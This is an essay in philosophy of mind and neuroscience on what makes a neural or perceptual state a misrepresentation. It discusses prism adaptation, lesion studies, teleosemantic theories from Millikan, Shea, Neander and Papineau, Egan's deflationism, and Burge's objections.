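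Researchers could help to separate these explanations by teaching the mice that a new sound means they should run through the reward zone without stopping. If the same cells then made the mice lick early without the sound but run on with it, the cells would be providing information about place that the mice could use in different ways. If the cells made the mice lick with or without the sound, it would be more plausible that the cells were triggering the licking itself.

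The virtual track also makes it harder to say what the mouse's place cells are for, because the mouse was running in place and was never really halfway along a track. If the cells' function is to locate the mouse in its physical surroundings, their activity was inaccurate throughout the experiment, even when it led to a reward. If learning has given them the function of tracking its position on the virtual track, their activity was accurate until the stimulation. Only the second function gives the expected result, that the extra licks came from an error and the successful trials did not. Someone who relied only on the cells' evolutionary history would have to describe their function broadly enough to include virtual places.

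### When a part is broken

The electrodes and light pulses produced errors in neurons that could still work normally. In another experiment, Newsome and colleagues damaged neurons by injecting a toxin into a small part of MT in one half of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times the percentage of dots moving together to judge their direction in the opposite half of the visual field. Its judgements in the other half of the visual field did not get worse, nor did its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes.

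The current pushes the monkey's answers towards one direction, as if more dots were moving that way, whereas this lesion makes the motion harder to detect. When too few dots move together, the monkey has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. As with the stroke patient groping for the cup, these errors may not involve misrepresentation, because the monkey's brain may not have represented any direction.

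After damage to part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, frogs and toads snap at unsuitable objects, including ones far too large to eat, such as a hand. This part of the brain normally helps to restrain snapping, so without it more objects set off the response. The frog misrepresents the hand as prey only if the damage has changed how it classifies what it sees. It might still classify the hand correctly but be unable to hold back the snap. If it still tried to avoid large objects in other situations, that would be some evidence that it classifies them correctly.

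This frog's snap is misdirected because snapping is for catching food. The damaged tissue malfunctions because it fails at a different purpose, such as limiting which objects the frog snaps at. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, the snap is misdirected but no tissue is malfunctioning.

Behaviour alone does not always show whether something is broken. Bielecka and Marcinów describe Gus, a polar bear in New York's Central Park Zoo who swam in figures of eight for 80 per cent of his waking hours. Polar bears in the wild swim for miles, and when the keepers gave Gus barrels to play with, the compulsive swimming fell to 10 per cent. The improvement suggests that his surroundings, rather than a fault in his brain, caused much of the problem, although it does not rule out a vulnerability in Gus himself or show whether he misrepresented anything.

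The barrels suggest a rough test. If suitable conditions restore normal behaviour at once, the relevant mechanisms have probably kept their abilities. Insects passed a version of this test when light came from overhead, and so did the monkeys on trials without a current. A monkey with a lesion in MT fails it, because seeing ordinary dots does not restore the missing cells. Even so, the monkey returned to its earlier level of performance within a week of daily practice. Another monkey, which had lost all of MT on one side, improved but never fully recovered. Newsome and colleagues conclude that other pathways contributed to the recovery, so a delayed return to normal behaviour does not show that the original part is working again.

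### Eyes turned upside down

In experiments that began in the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs, newts and fish by 180 degrees. In some animals, the optic nerve then had to grow back. Weiler (1961) explains that the regrowing fibres connected to the brain according to their original position in the eye, as if the eye had not been rotated. The animals could see separate objects again but moved in the wrong direction when they reacted to them.

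Suppose a fly is 3 centimetres to the right of the centre of the eye's field and 4 centimetres above it. The rotated eye sends the brain the signals that would normally come from a fly 3 centimetres to the left and 4 below, so the animal strikes there and misses by 10 centimetres. In general, a strike at a fly at position (x, y) goes to (−x, −y) and misses by 2√(x² + y²), which is twice the fly's distance from the centre. In similar experiments, a lure in any quarter of the visual field made the animal search in the opposite direction.

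So far, the explanation includes only light, nerve fibres and movements. If we say that the frog misrepresents where the fly is, we add that its visual state was supposed to correspond to the fly's position. The state's obvious purpose is to guide the strike to food, and relative to this purpose it puts the fly in the wrong place. We could also say, as with someone wearing prism glasses, that the information is good but wrongly connected to movement.

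It is harder to decide whether the frog has a malfunction. When experimenters turned the eyes back, normal reactions returned, so neither the eyes nor the brain had lost their abilities. In Sperry's animals, the regrowing fibres reconnected each part of the eye to its usual place in the brain, as such fibres presumably did in the animals' ancestors. This restores accurate strikes when the eye is upright but makes them miss when it is rotated. Each part may therefore be performing its function while the visual system as a whole cannot perform its own. Whether we call this a malfunction depends on whether we are describing the parts or the whole system.

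### Learning to reach through prisms

People who put on prism glasses also miss at first, but with practice they reach the target again. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the other side for a while. A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose the glasses make everything appear 10 centimetres too far to the right, and each reach leads the person to correct a fifth of the remaining error. After n reaches, the error in centimetres is

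10 × 0.8ⁿ.

The first reach misses by 10 centimetres, the sixth by 3.3 and the eleventh by 1.1. By then the person is aiming 8.9 centimetres to the left of where the target appears. If they now take the glasses off, their next reach will land 8.9 centimetres to the left of the target. Real learning is less regular, but the after-effect has the same explanation.

The after-effect is an error that a healthy person makes in ordinary surroundings, because they have adapted to conditions that no longer hold. The rough test for damage gives the wrong result here, since it counts a failure to recover at once as a sign that something is broken. Whether the visual state itself is inaccurate depends on which history sets the standard. By the standard of a lifetime of ordinary seeing, the state places the target correctly, and the error lies in how it guides the hand. But if the recent practice has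 given the state a new function, it may now represent a place to the left of the target, which would make the state inaccurate.

Animals with rotated eyes do not adapt in this way and keep reacting in the wrong direction. Weiler concludes from the experiments that the connections form through orderly growth, not learning. People's brains respond to a miss by making the next one smaller, which suggests that people have an internal standard that these animals lack. The corrections have a direction, shrink as the hand gets closer to the target, and stop when it arrives. This is good evidence that reaching the target is the person's goal and not just the researcher's.

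But the corrections may be better evidence about reaching than about vision. A person looking through prisms sees both the target and the hand shifted to the right by the same amount. When the hand touches the target, the two appear in the same place, even if that place is 10 centimetres from where they really are. The person can therefore learn to reach perfectly while the target still appears in the wrong place. Because the corrections remove the gap between hand and target, they show that there is a standard for the movement, but not whether the visual state is accurate.

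Corrections can also go wrong. Suppose someone reaches for a target without seeing their hand, and a screen shows the hand 5 centimetres to the left of its actual position. An accurate reach will look like a miss. If the person learns from this, they will start reaching too far to the right, and the screen will show their hand reaching the target. Their brain is reducing the error it can detect while making the reach less accurate. If reaches were judged only by the error that the brain's correction process reduces, this would count as an improvement.

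A person first reaching through prisms misses the target, just as a frog with rotated eyes misses its prey. Only the person will later adapt, but it seems strange to deny that the frog's strike is an error just because the frog can't learn from it. Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, and a defender of this requirement could reply that a system can detect an error without correcting it. A frog that expects food and gets none may detect its failure and still strike again in the same wrong direction.

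Bielecka and Marcinów face a harder version of this problem because they consider animals with delusions, and these animals by hypothesis can't detect that they are wrong. They keep Bickhard's account, on which something has a function if it currently helps the organism to maintain itself. But they add Millikan's appeal to history, so that a state can fail at its function even when the animal cannot find this out. The same addition would cover a frog that doesn't detect its error. Its ancestors caught flies with upright eyes, and on a selection theory that is enough to make the strike a failure. Someone who rejects the appeal to history would have to rely on what the frog's strikes contribute to its survival, or on what they would contribute if its eyes were the right way up.

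## What a purpose adds to the explanation of a failure

A person wearing prism glasses for the first time reaches for a cup and misses it by 10 centimetres. A physiologist who knew enough could trace the light through the glasses to the retina, follow the activity it causes through the brain to the muscles, and predict exactly where the hand would land. The physiologist could do this without mentioning content, error or purpose. If this causal account is complete, misrepresentation seems to have nothing left to explain.

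The problem remains for those who believe in neural representations, because they usually hold that one brain state affects another only through its physical properties. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) gives the example of Moniac, a computer that uses water in tanks to work out how money flows through the British economy. The water levels stand for national income, imports and tax, but the water would flow in the same way if they stood for nothing.

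The physiologist's account arguably explains the movement but not the failure, since whether the reach failed depends on where the cup was and whether the person was reaching for it. The physiologist can easily add that the cup was 10 centimetres to the left of the hand, so a defender of content has to show that calling the case a misrepresentation explains something that this longer causal account does not.

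### Many misses with one explanation

Shea thinks that content explains patterns in how a system deals with its surroundings across many occasions. Not every pattern qualifies. When a river sweeps a spider downstream, nothing about the spider's journey calls for representation. On Shea's theory, representational systems have three marks:

- **Robust outcomes.** The system produces a certain result in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. A squirrel, for example, gets nuts from a bird feeder despite the wind and a "squirrel-proof" collar.
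- **Stabilised outcomes.** The system tends to produce this result now partly because of what followed from producing it before. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival.
- **Exploitable relations.** Parts of the system correlate with relevant features of the environment, or share their structure, and the system uses this to produce the result.

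Shea calls a result a task function if it is both robust and stabilised, though he also allows a designer's intentions to take the place of stabilisation. The three marks tend to occur together because selection and learning favour dependable ways of getting useful results, and tracking the environment is often a good way to get them dependably.

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line to a power source. Suppose the power source is 10 metres from the start. A register r tracks the machine's distance from the start, and the machine calculates

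δ = 10 − r.

The machine moves forwards if δ is positive, backwards if δ is negative, and stops when δ is zero. It ends up at the power source from any point on the line and after any push. If a fault makes the register read 3 metres too high, the machine will stop at 7 metres, because r is then 10. Shea would explain the failure by saying that r misrepresents the machine's position.

This explanation covers a machine that started at 2 metres, one that started at 15, and one that somebody pushed halfway. Their motors ran at different speeds and in different directions, but the machines all stopped at 7 metres because they misrepresented their position by the same amount. Shea uses the term "bridging" for grouping together episodes that differ at the sensors and motors but involve the same relation to something further away.

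Contents also help predict which errors will occur together. Shea describes a visual system that first computes the colour and motion of small patches, then combines these results to compute the motion of whole surfaces. A mistake about the colour of a patch is likely to lead to a mistake about the motion of a surface. If signals travel only forwards, a mistake that arises at the later stage won't affect the earlier stage.

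It is less clear how much of this requires a purpose. Shea imagines that an earthquake in a workshop assembles a copy of the machine by chance. The copy's behaviour is robust from the start, since it reaches the same point from anywhere on the line. If a random event then makes it go reliably to 7 metres instead of 10, nothing yet determines whether it is failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. Once charging at 10 metres has kept the machine running for a while, the same change counts as a failure. The explanation is therefore general because the behaviour is robust, but it takes the machine's history to distinguish success from failure.

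Shea argues for speaking of representation here, rather than only of correlation, robustness and history, because separate explanations in those terms would be very complex and would miss the fact that the three tend to occur together. Someone who recognises that they do, and uses this in explanations, disagrees with Shea only about the word "representation".

The explanatory benefit varies, however. Shea accepts that a thermostat with one sensor for sunlight and another for heat may have states with content, although describing them as such would explain little or nothing more than a causal description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson doubts that Shea's boundary between representational and other systems matters for explanation at all. The thermostat gives this doubt some support, since it falls on the representational side of the boundary even though treating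 it as representational adds little to the explanation.

### What the firing pin doesn't do

William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, describes Ramsey's answer as a "job description", a role that the state has to play in the system. Correlating with something isn't enough. Ramsey's example is the firing pin of a rifle, which shoots forward when someone pulls the trigger. Saying that the pin's movement represents the pull of a finger and tells the cartridge to fire adds nothing to the mechanical explanation, because every step of that description corresponds to a mechanical step.

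The rifle also shows that a purpose can make an event a failure without making it a misrepresentation. If someone drops the rifle and it goes off, it has malfunctioned, because it is meant to fire only when someone pulls the trigger. Saying that the firing pin misrepresented the position of a finger adds nothing to the explanation of the accident.

Shea reaches a similar conclusion about the bacteria that follow a bar magnet upwards to their death. Moving away from oxygen is a stabilised outcome of their behaviour, but not a robust one. The bacteria line up with a magnetic field even when they are dead. On Shea's theory, their magnets have a function but no content, and we can explain the fatal journey as a failure of that function without mentioning misrepresentation.

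### How the past explains a present movement

A further objection to theories that rely on history is that only the present state of the brain can move an arm. Swampman, the accidental replica of Donald Davidson, would reach for a cup and miss while wearing prism glasses, just as Davidson would. So what happened to a person's ancestors, or to the person last year, seems irrelevant to why the hand moved.

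In a 1988 book on explaining behaviour, Fred Dretske distinguishes the event that triggers a movement from the events that connected a brain state to that movement. Suppose a dog has learned that the jingle of its lead comes before a walk, and now runs to the front door when it hears the sound. Somebody drops keys that jingle in the same way, and the dog runs to the door. The falling keys explain why it ran at that moment, but not why the brain state produced by the sound sends the dog to the door rather than to its bowl. That connection formed because, during learning, the state carried information that a walk was coming. Dretske calls such facts the structuring cause of the behaviour.

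The dog's history also explains the failure. The state makes the dog run to the door because it used to occur when a walk was coming, and the run is fruitless because this time there is no walk. The past left behind the connection that now makes the dog run, so it need not act from a distance. An accidental copy of the dog would run in the same way, but its connection would have a different explanation, just as identical dents in two cars could come from hail in one case and a lamp post in the other.

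A critic can accept this and still object that, once the connection exists, its origin makes no difference to the run. Shea responds with a distinction from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area. On each attempt, particular bits of wood press against each other, but the peg's squareness explains why every attempt fails, whichever bits touch. In the same way, content might explain a pattern of behaviour even if neural activity causes each instance of it. Shea leaves open whether content also causes anything. But a critic who reserves real causation for the most basic level would also have to deny it to neurons, since molecules could explain what neurons do.

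The peg's squareness, however, is a present feature, while the dog's training is in the past. The comparison shows that an explanation can be general without naming the particular cause, but it doesn't show that a past event can be part of an explanation. Showing that requires Dretske's point that we sometimes want to know why a connection exists, as well as what triggered the behaviour.

Dretske thinks this form of explanation works for learning but not for natural selection, partly because learning changes the connections in an individual dog's brain, while selection only changes which animals survive and breed. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Shea think the explanation extends to selection. A frog inherited its connections from ancestors that bred successfully partly because of what those connections did, so the ancestors' success helps explain why the frog has them.

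Ramsey objects that Dretske's account counts too many states as representations. A state may have come to control a movement because it tended to indicate something, even if it now only passes on a cause, as a gun's firing pin does. A structuring cause therefore explains why the state is connected to the movement, but a further argument has to show that the state represents anything.

### Explaining impairment

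Karen Neander's argument for purposes starts from physiology. Physiologists describe how a system works when it is functioning properly, and explain an impairment as a departure from that. A visual system can break down in more ways than any textbook could describe, so textbooks describe a healthy system, and a neurologist uses that description to work out what someone with a particular injury will be unable to do.

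Suppose an injury to area MT leaves a patient unable to judge motion. We explain this by saying that the tissue is supposed to process information about motion and no longer can. This explanation requires that the tissue still have that function after losing the ability to perform it, as it would on a selection theory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that biology needs this notion of malfunction. Others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning, but this view has trouble explaining why defects that most people share, such as tooth decay, are abnormal.

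Even if Neander is right about impairment, her point doesn't apply to the person in the prism glasses, who is healthy. The workings of a properly functioning visual system, together with the optics of the glasses, already explain where the hand goes. To count the visual state as an error, Neander has to use her own theory of content, on which a state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. On this theory, a healthy system can be wrong in unusual conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of colour-contrast illusions, in which something that is not red may produce the state that represents red.

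In Neander's account, neurologists therefore use purposes to identify what a damaged part should be able to do, and vision scientists use them to identify which cause a state should have. Someone could accept the argument from physiology and still hold another theory of content, because we can explain an inability to judge motion without appealing to any false representation of motion.

### What would have made the action succeed

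Another approach is to ask what would have had to be true for an action to work. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau (1993) distinguishes explaining what someone does from explaining what they achieve. Suppose Joan wants milk and believes that opening the fridge will get her some. Her desire and belief explain why she opens the fridge, whether or not there is milk in it. If we also know whether her belief is true, we can explain why she does or doesn't get the milk.

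One could instead follow the physiologist's strategy, explaining why she opened the fridge and then noting that it was empty. Papineau concedes that this may avoid mentioning truth, but thinks it misses a general pattern. People who look in the wrong cupboard, wait at the wrong stop or dial an old number do different things, but they all fail because they act on a false belief.

Success semantics, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1927, turns this pattern into a theory of content. On Papineau's formulation, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that the actions it produces together with desires will satisfy those desires. Joan's belief is about milk in the fridge because milk in the fridge would make her action succeed.

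People rarely act on one belief alone. To get milk, Joan needs to be right that there is milk in the fridge and right about where the fridge is. Her action fails if she opens the fridge and finds no milk, or if she walks into the wrong room, so we cannot tell from the failure alone which belief was false. Defining a belief's truth condition as what guarantees success if her other beliefs are true would be circular, because the definition already relies on the notion of truth.

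Papineau proposes to work out the contents of all Joan's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Suppose beliefs A and B guide her when she wants milk, and B and C guide her when she wants cheese. Her trip for milk succeeds if the milk is in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. Her trip for cheese succeeds if the cheese is in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. Both trips require the fridge to be in the kitchen, so that should be the content of B, which guides both. The content of A is then that the milk is in the fridge, and the content of C is that the cheese is in the fridge.

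But both trips also require the fridge door to open and gravity to keep working. By the same reasoning, belief B would be partly about gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for Papineau, because people may have no beliefs about such background conditions. It adds that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete set of true beliefs might not guarantee success. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, but none is generally accepted.

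Success semantics mentions beliefs, desires and results but not purposes. Papineau argues that it also needs something to fix what people desire. Suppose we reinterpret Joan as wanting juice and believing that opening the fridge will get her juice. If that belief is true, opening the fridge will satisfy that desire. The link between truth and success holds equally well on both interpretations, so we cannot use it to decide which is right. Papineau therefore identifies what a desire is for with the result that led natural selection or learning to favour that desire.

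Explaining a desire's content by its biological purpose works better for hunger than for unusual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which selection cannot have favoured, and a desire for sunny weather, which can do nothing to bring that weather about. Papineau could reply that these desires combine concepts that got their contents in simpler desires and beliefs, but he would need to explain in detail how they combine. To explain a failure by a false belief, we therefore need to know what the person wanted, and we need a biological purpose only if biological purposes give desires their contents.

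### The kimu and the red flag

Paul Pietroski uses a thought experiment to test whether a history of selection gives a brain state the content that explains behaviour. The kimu are imaginary creatures that could not see colours until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

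Pietroski thinks that B represents red. On Millikan's theory, B represents a place free of snorf, because it benefited the kimu's ancestors only by leading them to such places. Suppose someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and a kimu sees the flag and walks over. The kimu may never have met a snorf and would not recognise one. If B represents red, the kimu has seen the flag correctly, but if B represents a place free of snorf, the kimu has made a fatal mistake.

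Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it, and asks how else a tortoise could represent food, given that nobody can see nutritional value. Carolyn Price defends the same content by arguing that it makes better sense of the behaviour, since avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that wanting to see red may be reason enough, and that cognitive science may not aim to find good reasons for what animals do.

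Another reason to think B means "red" is that the kimu would have stayed away if the flag had been green, but would have come whether or not the snorf was there. If B meant "no snorf here", we would expect the sight of a snorf to make the kimu turn back, but it does not. Millikan can answer that such a simple creature need not connect B with anything else it sees. That is possible, but then B's supposed content doesn't help us predict what the kimu will do next.

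Selection still explains why the kimu have a mechanism that draws them to red, and why walking into the crowd is a failure of that mechanism. But the same history is compatible with different contents for B. On Neander's theory, B represents red, because selection favoured a system that responded to red and the kimu never had a system that responded to the absence of snorf. The kimu's walk is then misdirected, given what the mechanism is for, even though its brain represented the flag accurately and it saw something red, as it wanted.

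### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that neuroscientists talk about content, but denies that content provides the explanation. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she holds that the same kind of brain state could have had a different content or none, and that researchers ascribe content for practical reasons. On her view, the ascription is a gloss, an informal characterisation of what a computational theory describes in other terms. Mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss.

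In one possible computational theory of reaching, for example, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. The theory specifies the steps of the calculation and how neurons carry them out. It also has what Egan calls an ecological component, which includes the correlations between brain states and things in the organism's normal environment. These facts explain why performing the calculation is enough for successful reaching in that environment.

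The account can explain failures in the same way. Suppose a person's unseen hand is at 0 centimetres and the target is at 30, but prism glasses produce the visual state that normally goes with a target at 40. The brain calculates 40 − 0 = 40, and the hand lands 10 centimetres too far to the right. The calculation was correct, but the usual correlation between the visual state and the target's position did not hold. Calling the state a misrepresentation conveniently groups this reach with other mistakes, but on Egan's view the explanation is already complete.

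Calling a correlation "normal" needs some justification, however, because the more common correlations are not always the ones that make reaches succeed. A reader of Egan's summary made a related objection by asking how theorists can identify the relevant correlations without already interpreting what the system is doing. Egan answered that a theorist starts with the capacity to be explained, such as knowing where an object is, and tests which features of the environment correlate with its successful use. Describing the capacity in terms of knowledge doesn't make the explanation representational.

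This reply is fair, but it still needs a standard that makes hitting the target the success to explain. For Egan, the theorist's interest sets that standard. She allows a researcher to say that a frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the researcher is studying the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. Shea objects that the context a system operates in is as much a fact about the system as its internal structure, so context can help determine content, not just a useful description. People wearing prism glasses correct their reaches whether or not a theorist is watching, which gives Shea some support. But Egan could include the goal of hitting the target in her ecological component without giving the visual state a content.

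Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, which treats representations as useful fictions. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, criticise its two halves as "uneasy bedfellows", since Egan is a realist about the brain states that carry content but not about the content. Hutto and Myin, in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, argue that if talk of content is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing mental representations disappears. They take this to support their own view that some forms of cognition have no content. Egan can reply that a convenient label may still be worth having because it connects calculations in the brain with the abilities, such as seeing and reaching, that researchers set out to explain.

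### What the word does for scientists

Richmond thinks that philosophers should start by asking what the notion of representation helps scientists to do, rather than what a representation is. In his view, they look for a definition because they assume that scientists explain things by attributing a special property to the brain. He compares neuroscientists to someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. By treating its electrical pulses as ones and zeros, the finder can use arithmetic or logic to model how the pulses affect one another.

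On this view, scientists use the structure of the environment to model the brain. For example, the edges and shapes in an image are related to whether it shows a face. If the brain reliably gets from the edges to the right answer, that relationship is a good model of what happens in between. When researchers say that the fusiform face area represents faces, they are specifying which part of the model goes with which part of the brain.

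The model won't fit every case, since people sometimes miss a face or see one in an electrical outlet. Richmond regards "misrepresentation" as a label for cases that depart from the pattern researchers most want to explain. Researchers can often leave these cases out, as a mineralogist sets aside imperfect crystals. A model that included every mistake due to boredom, tiredness or too much coffee would be more accurate but harder to learn from. Other mistakes are worth including, such as the tendency to see faces in objects, which reveals something about how the brain recognises real faces.

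Evolution and design make it more likely that the environment will be a good model of a system's insides, but Richmond argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a model to succeed. A steam engine's governor has a designer, for example, but engineers understand it without describing its parts as representations.

Richmond's account explains why neuroscientists can keep talking about errors while philosophers disagree about what makes something an error. It also raises a problem for Shea's appeal to predictions about which errors occur together, since a good model of the causal structure of the visual system would yield the same predictions. The account is less helpful on whether an animal has gone wrong when nobody is modelling it. An insect circling a lamp all night seems to be failing at something whether or not any scientist is interested in it. Richmond does not deny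 this, but holds that we can understand how representational explanations work without settling the question.

### Questions about one missed reach

Whether the explanation of the missed cup needs a purpose depends on the question.

| Question | Does the answer need a purpose? |
|---|---|
| Why did the hand land where it did? | No. The glasses, nerves and muscles explain it. |
| Why does this visual state send the hand to that place? | It needs a history of learning, which may also have given the state a purpose. |
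| Why do reaches along different paths all end 10 centimetres to the right? | No. A constant shift between the visual state and the cup explains it. |
| Why is landing there a failure? | Yes. The reach was for the cup. |
| Why is the visual state wrong, as well as the reach? | Yes, on a teleological account, which must also explain why the state is about the cup's position. |

The physiologist can answer the question about where the hand landed and, by studying many reaches, the question about the constant shift. But the physiologist can't tell from either answer whether the movement failed, because that depends on what the movement was for.

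If someone who wants a drink reaches for a glass and misses, the reach fails by the standard of an ordinary goal. We can tell this without knowing how vision evolved. The function that the visual system was selected for matters when we ask whether the visual state was also at fault, or whether the information was good but was used badly to guide the arm.

A change of goal can change what counts as a failure even if the brain stays the same. Baker and colleagues describe a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't matter for finding food, but it does if the rat is looking for a place to climb out. Suppose the rat's brain registers the layout of the maze in detail but hardly registers the texture of the walls. Recording its neurons could reveal this and help predict every turn it takes. The missing information helps explain why the rat fails to escape when it slips off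 a smooth wall, but nothing has gone wrong if the rat lacks the same information while looking for food and runs straight to it.

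## Whether being accurate is the same as serving a purpose

A false representation can be useful. A rabbit that bolts at a rustle in the grass may be wrong that a fox is there and still be better off than a calmer rabbit. Accuracy can also be useless, as when a rabbit correctly detects a fox just as the fox's jaws close on it. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that accuracy cannot depend on purpose in the way that teleological accounts require.

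### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose an animal has a brain state that makes it flee. If a predator is near and the animal stays, it loses 100 units of whatever matters for survival and reproduction. If it flees when no predator is near, it loses 1 unit in wasted energy and feeding time. To keep the sums simple, the other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability that a predator is near, staying costs 100p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p. Fleeing is the better choice whenever

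100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101,

which is about 1 per cent.

Now suppose the animal hears 100 rustles. Predators cause 5 of them and the wind causes the other 95.

| When the alarm goes off | Predators missed | Needless flights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 0 | 500 |
| At 4 of the 5 predators, and never at the wind | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| At every rustle | 0 | 95 | 95 |

The alarm with the lowest overall losses is wrong 95 times in 100, but it does slightly better than one that never gives a false alarm and misses one predator in five.

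This is a problem for any theory on which a state represents whatever usually causes it. The alarm that serves the animal best, which wind usually sets off, would then represent the wind, so it would be accurate during the 95 needless flights and false during the 5 that save the animal's life.

One could say instead that the alarm represents whatever is more likely when it goes off. Suppose a predator rustles the grass 0.1 per cent of the time and the wind does so 1.9 per cent of the time. When the alarm goes off, these probabilities rise to 5 and 95 per cent. Both are 50 times what they were, so this rule gives no reason to say that the alarm represents the predator rather than the wind.

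Some errors do more harm than others, and Baker and colleagues use this to make a similar point about animals that flee from a growing dark shape. A dark patch is not worth avoiding in itself, so researchers assume that the animal represents something dangerous.

### Does a false alarm do its job?

The alarm also seems to be a problem for teleology. If the best available alarm is nearly always false, it appears to serve its purpose even when it is false.

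But the table gives total losses over 100 rustles. Each false alarm loses the animal 1 unit and brings no benefit. Fleeing at every rustle is worthwhile only because 5 of the flights are from real predators. Without predators, an animal with the alarm would still lose 95 units and an animal without it would lose nothing, so selection would tend to remove the alarm.

Millikan bases her reply on this and on her view that Normal conditions need not be frequent. Her example in *Biosemantics* (1989) is young animals with protective colouring. Most of them get eaten anyway, but the colouring persists because it occasionally saves one. The alarm likewise exists because of the occasions when it was right, so it represents a predator even if the wind usually sets it off.

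In *The Function of Perception*, Graham distinguishes being effective from being reliable. A predator alarm is effective if it goes off when there is a predator, but unreliable if there is usually no predator when it goes off. An alarm can therefore work perfectly and still be false most of the times it goes off.

The reply depends on judging each flight by whether there is danger, not by how likely danger was. Papineau discusses the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which run into trees at the alarm call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles and look down at the call for snakes. For Papineau, a call is true when the monkeys' response would be appropriate to their survival. But if there is a 5 per cent chance of a leopard, running into a tree is a sensible precaution even when no leopard is there. If "appropriate" meant sensible given the odds, the call would represent a risk of leopards, and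 most false alarms would count as true.

A teleosemanticist can reply that climbing helped earlier monkeys only when there was a leopard to escape from. This is a good reason to prefer "leopard" to "risk of a leopard" as the alarm's content, but it isn't conclusive, because the odds of a leopard also help explain why such a sensitive alarm evolved. Natural selection may not fully determine which of the two contents the alarm has.

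### Burge's rabbit

Tyler Burge thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Origins of Perception* (2010), Burge argues that success in performing a biological function is a practical matter of fitness for survival, whereas truth and accuracy are not practical. In principle, biological success could occur with inaccuracy at every level, and biological failure could occur with accuracy. Burge calls this a "root mismatch" in the book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010).

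The book describes a rabbit-like animal that benefits from its false alarms. Each needless sprint makes it stronger and more agile, and so better at escaping real predators. Unlike the needless flights in the table, each of these sprints is useful on its own. Burge concludes that when the animal misrepresents the wind as a predator, its alarm has not failed at any biological function.

Graham replies that the alarm may have two functions, exercising the animal and representing danger. A false alarm exercises the animal but still fails at its second function. By Burge's reasoning, if producing sperm kept the testes healthy, sperm that fertilised nothing would not have failed either, which Graham considers absurd. The alarm must also do more than exercise the animal, because if it put the predator in the wrong place, the animal might use its strength and agility to run straight towards the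 predator.

Burge also argues more generally that selection favours states for causing useful behaviour, not for being accurate. Detecting a predator does not by itself help an animal survive, because only the behaviour that follows can. Graham answers that few traits help by themselves. A polar bear's white fur does not feed it, but matching the snow hides the bear from its prey. Matching the snow is therefore a function of the fur, and matching the world could likewise be a function of perception. If a function had to help by itself, pumping blood would not be a function of the heart.

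In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente gives a different reply, based on Dretske's theory. Suppose a brain state tends to occur when there is danger and comes to cause flight. If this helps the animal, selection gives the state two functions, to cause flight and to indicate danger. Similarly, a temperature sensor acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat. Because the brain state's two functions are distinct, it can perform one while failing at the other.

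Vicente adds that Burge's argument would also apply to simple sensory systems, which detect stimuli without perceiving objects. Burge thinks biology can fully explain these systems, but their states can also fail to indicate what they should and still cause useful behaviour. If that mismatch made accuracy more than biological, it would make sensory detection more than biological too.

These replies establish that corresponding to the world can be a biological function, but not that being accurate is the same as performing that function, and Graham does not claim that it is. Graham imagines an animal whose ancestors gradually stopped moving. It has no predators, feeds like a plant and reproduces alone. It still perceives its surroundings accurately, but its perceptions no longer guide any behaviour, so on the usual theories of function they would have no function.

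A teleosemanticist could say that the animal's visual states have lost their content, just as an emu's wings have lost the function of flight. Or they could say that the states keep the content they acquired when they were useful. Neither answer will satisfy someone who is sure that the animal still sees, and would have seen even without a useful past. As with Swampman, the strength of the objection depends on how much weight an intuition about an imaginary creature deserves.

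### Plants, paramecia and water pumps

Burge also objects that teleosemantics finds representation in organisms that merely respond to things. Many writers use "representation" for any state that correlates with something and has the function of doing so. Burge calls this the registration of information. In this sense, plants register light, single-celled paramecia register chemicals, and even a water pump registers the water level. Calling these states accurate or inaccurate would not improve the explanation, just as astronomy would gain nothing from describing a planet's position as a more or less accurate representation of its normal orbit.

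Burge thinks the science of vision is different because its theories are partly about accuracy and error. The same pattern of light on the retina can come from many arrangements of objects, and vision scientists try to explain how the brain nevertheless arrives at a representation of what is there. They also explain when it gets this wrong. For Burge, the sign of genuine perception is constancy, such as the ability to see a wall as the same shade of blue in bright and dim light.

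The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes many teleosemantic theories as very liberal about what counts as a representation. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Shea's is stricter, but a plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light could still meet the theory's requirement for robust behaviour.

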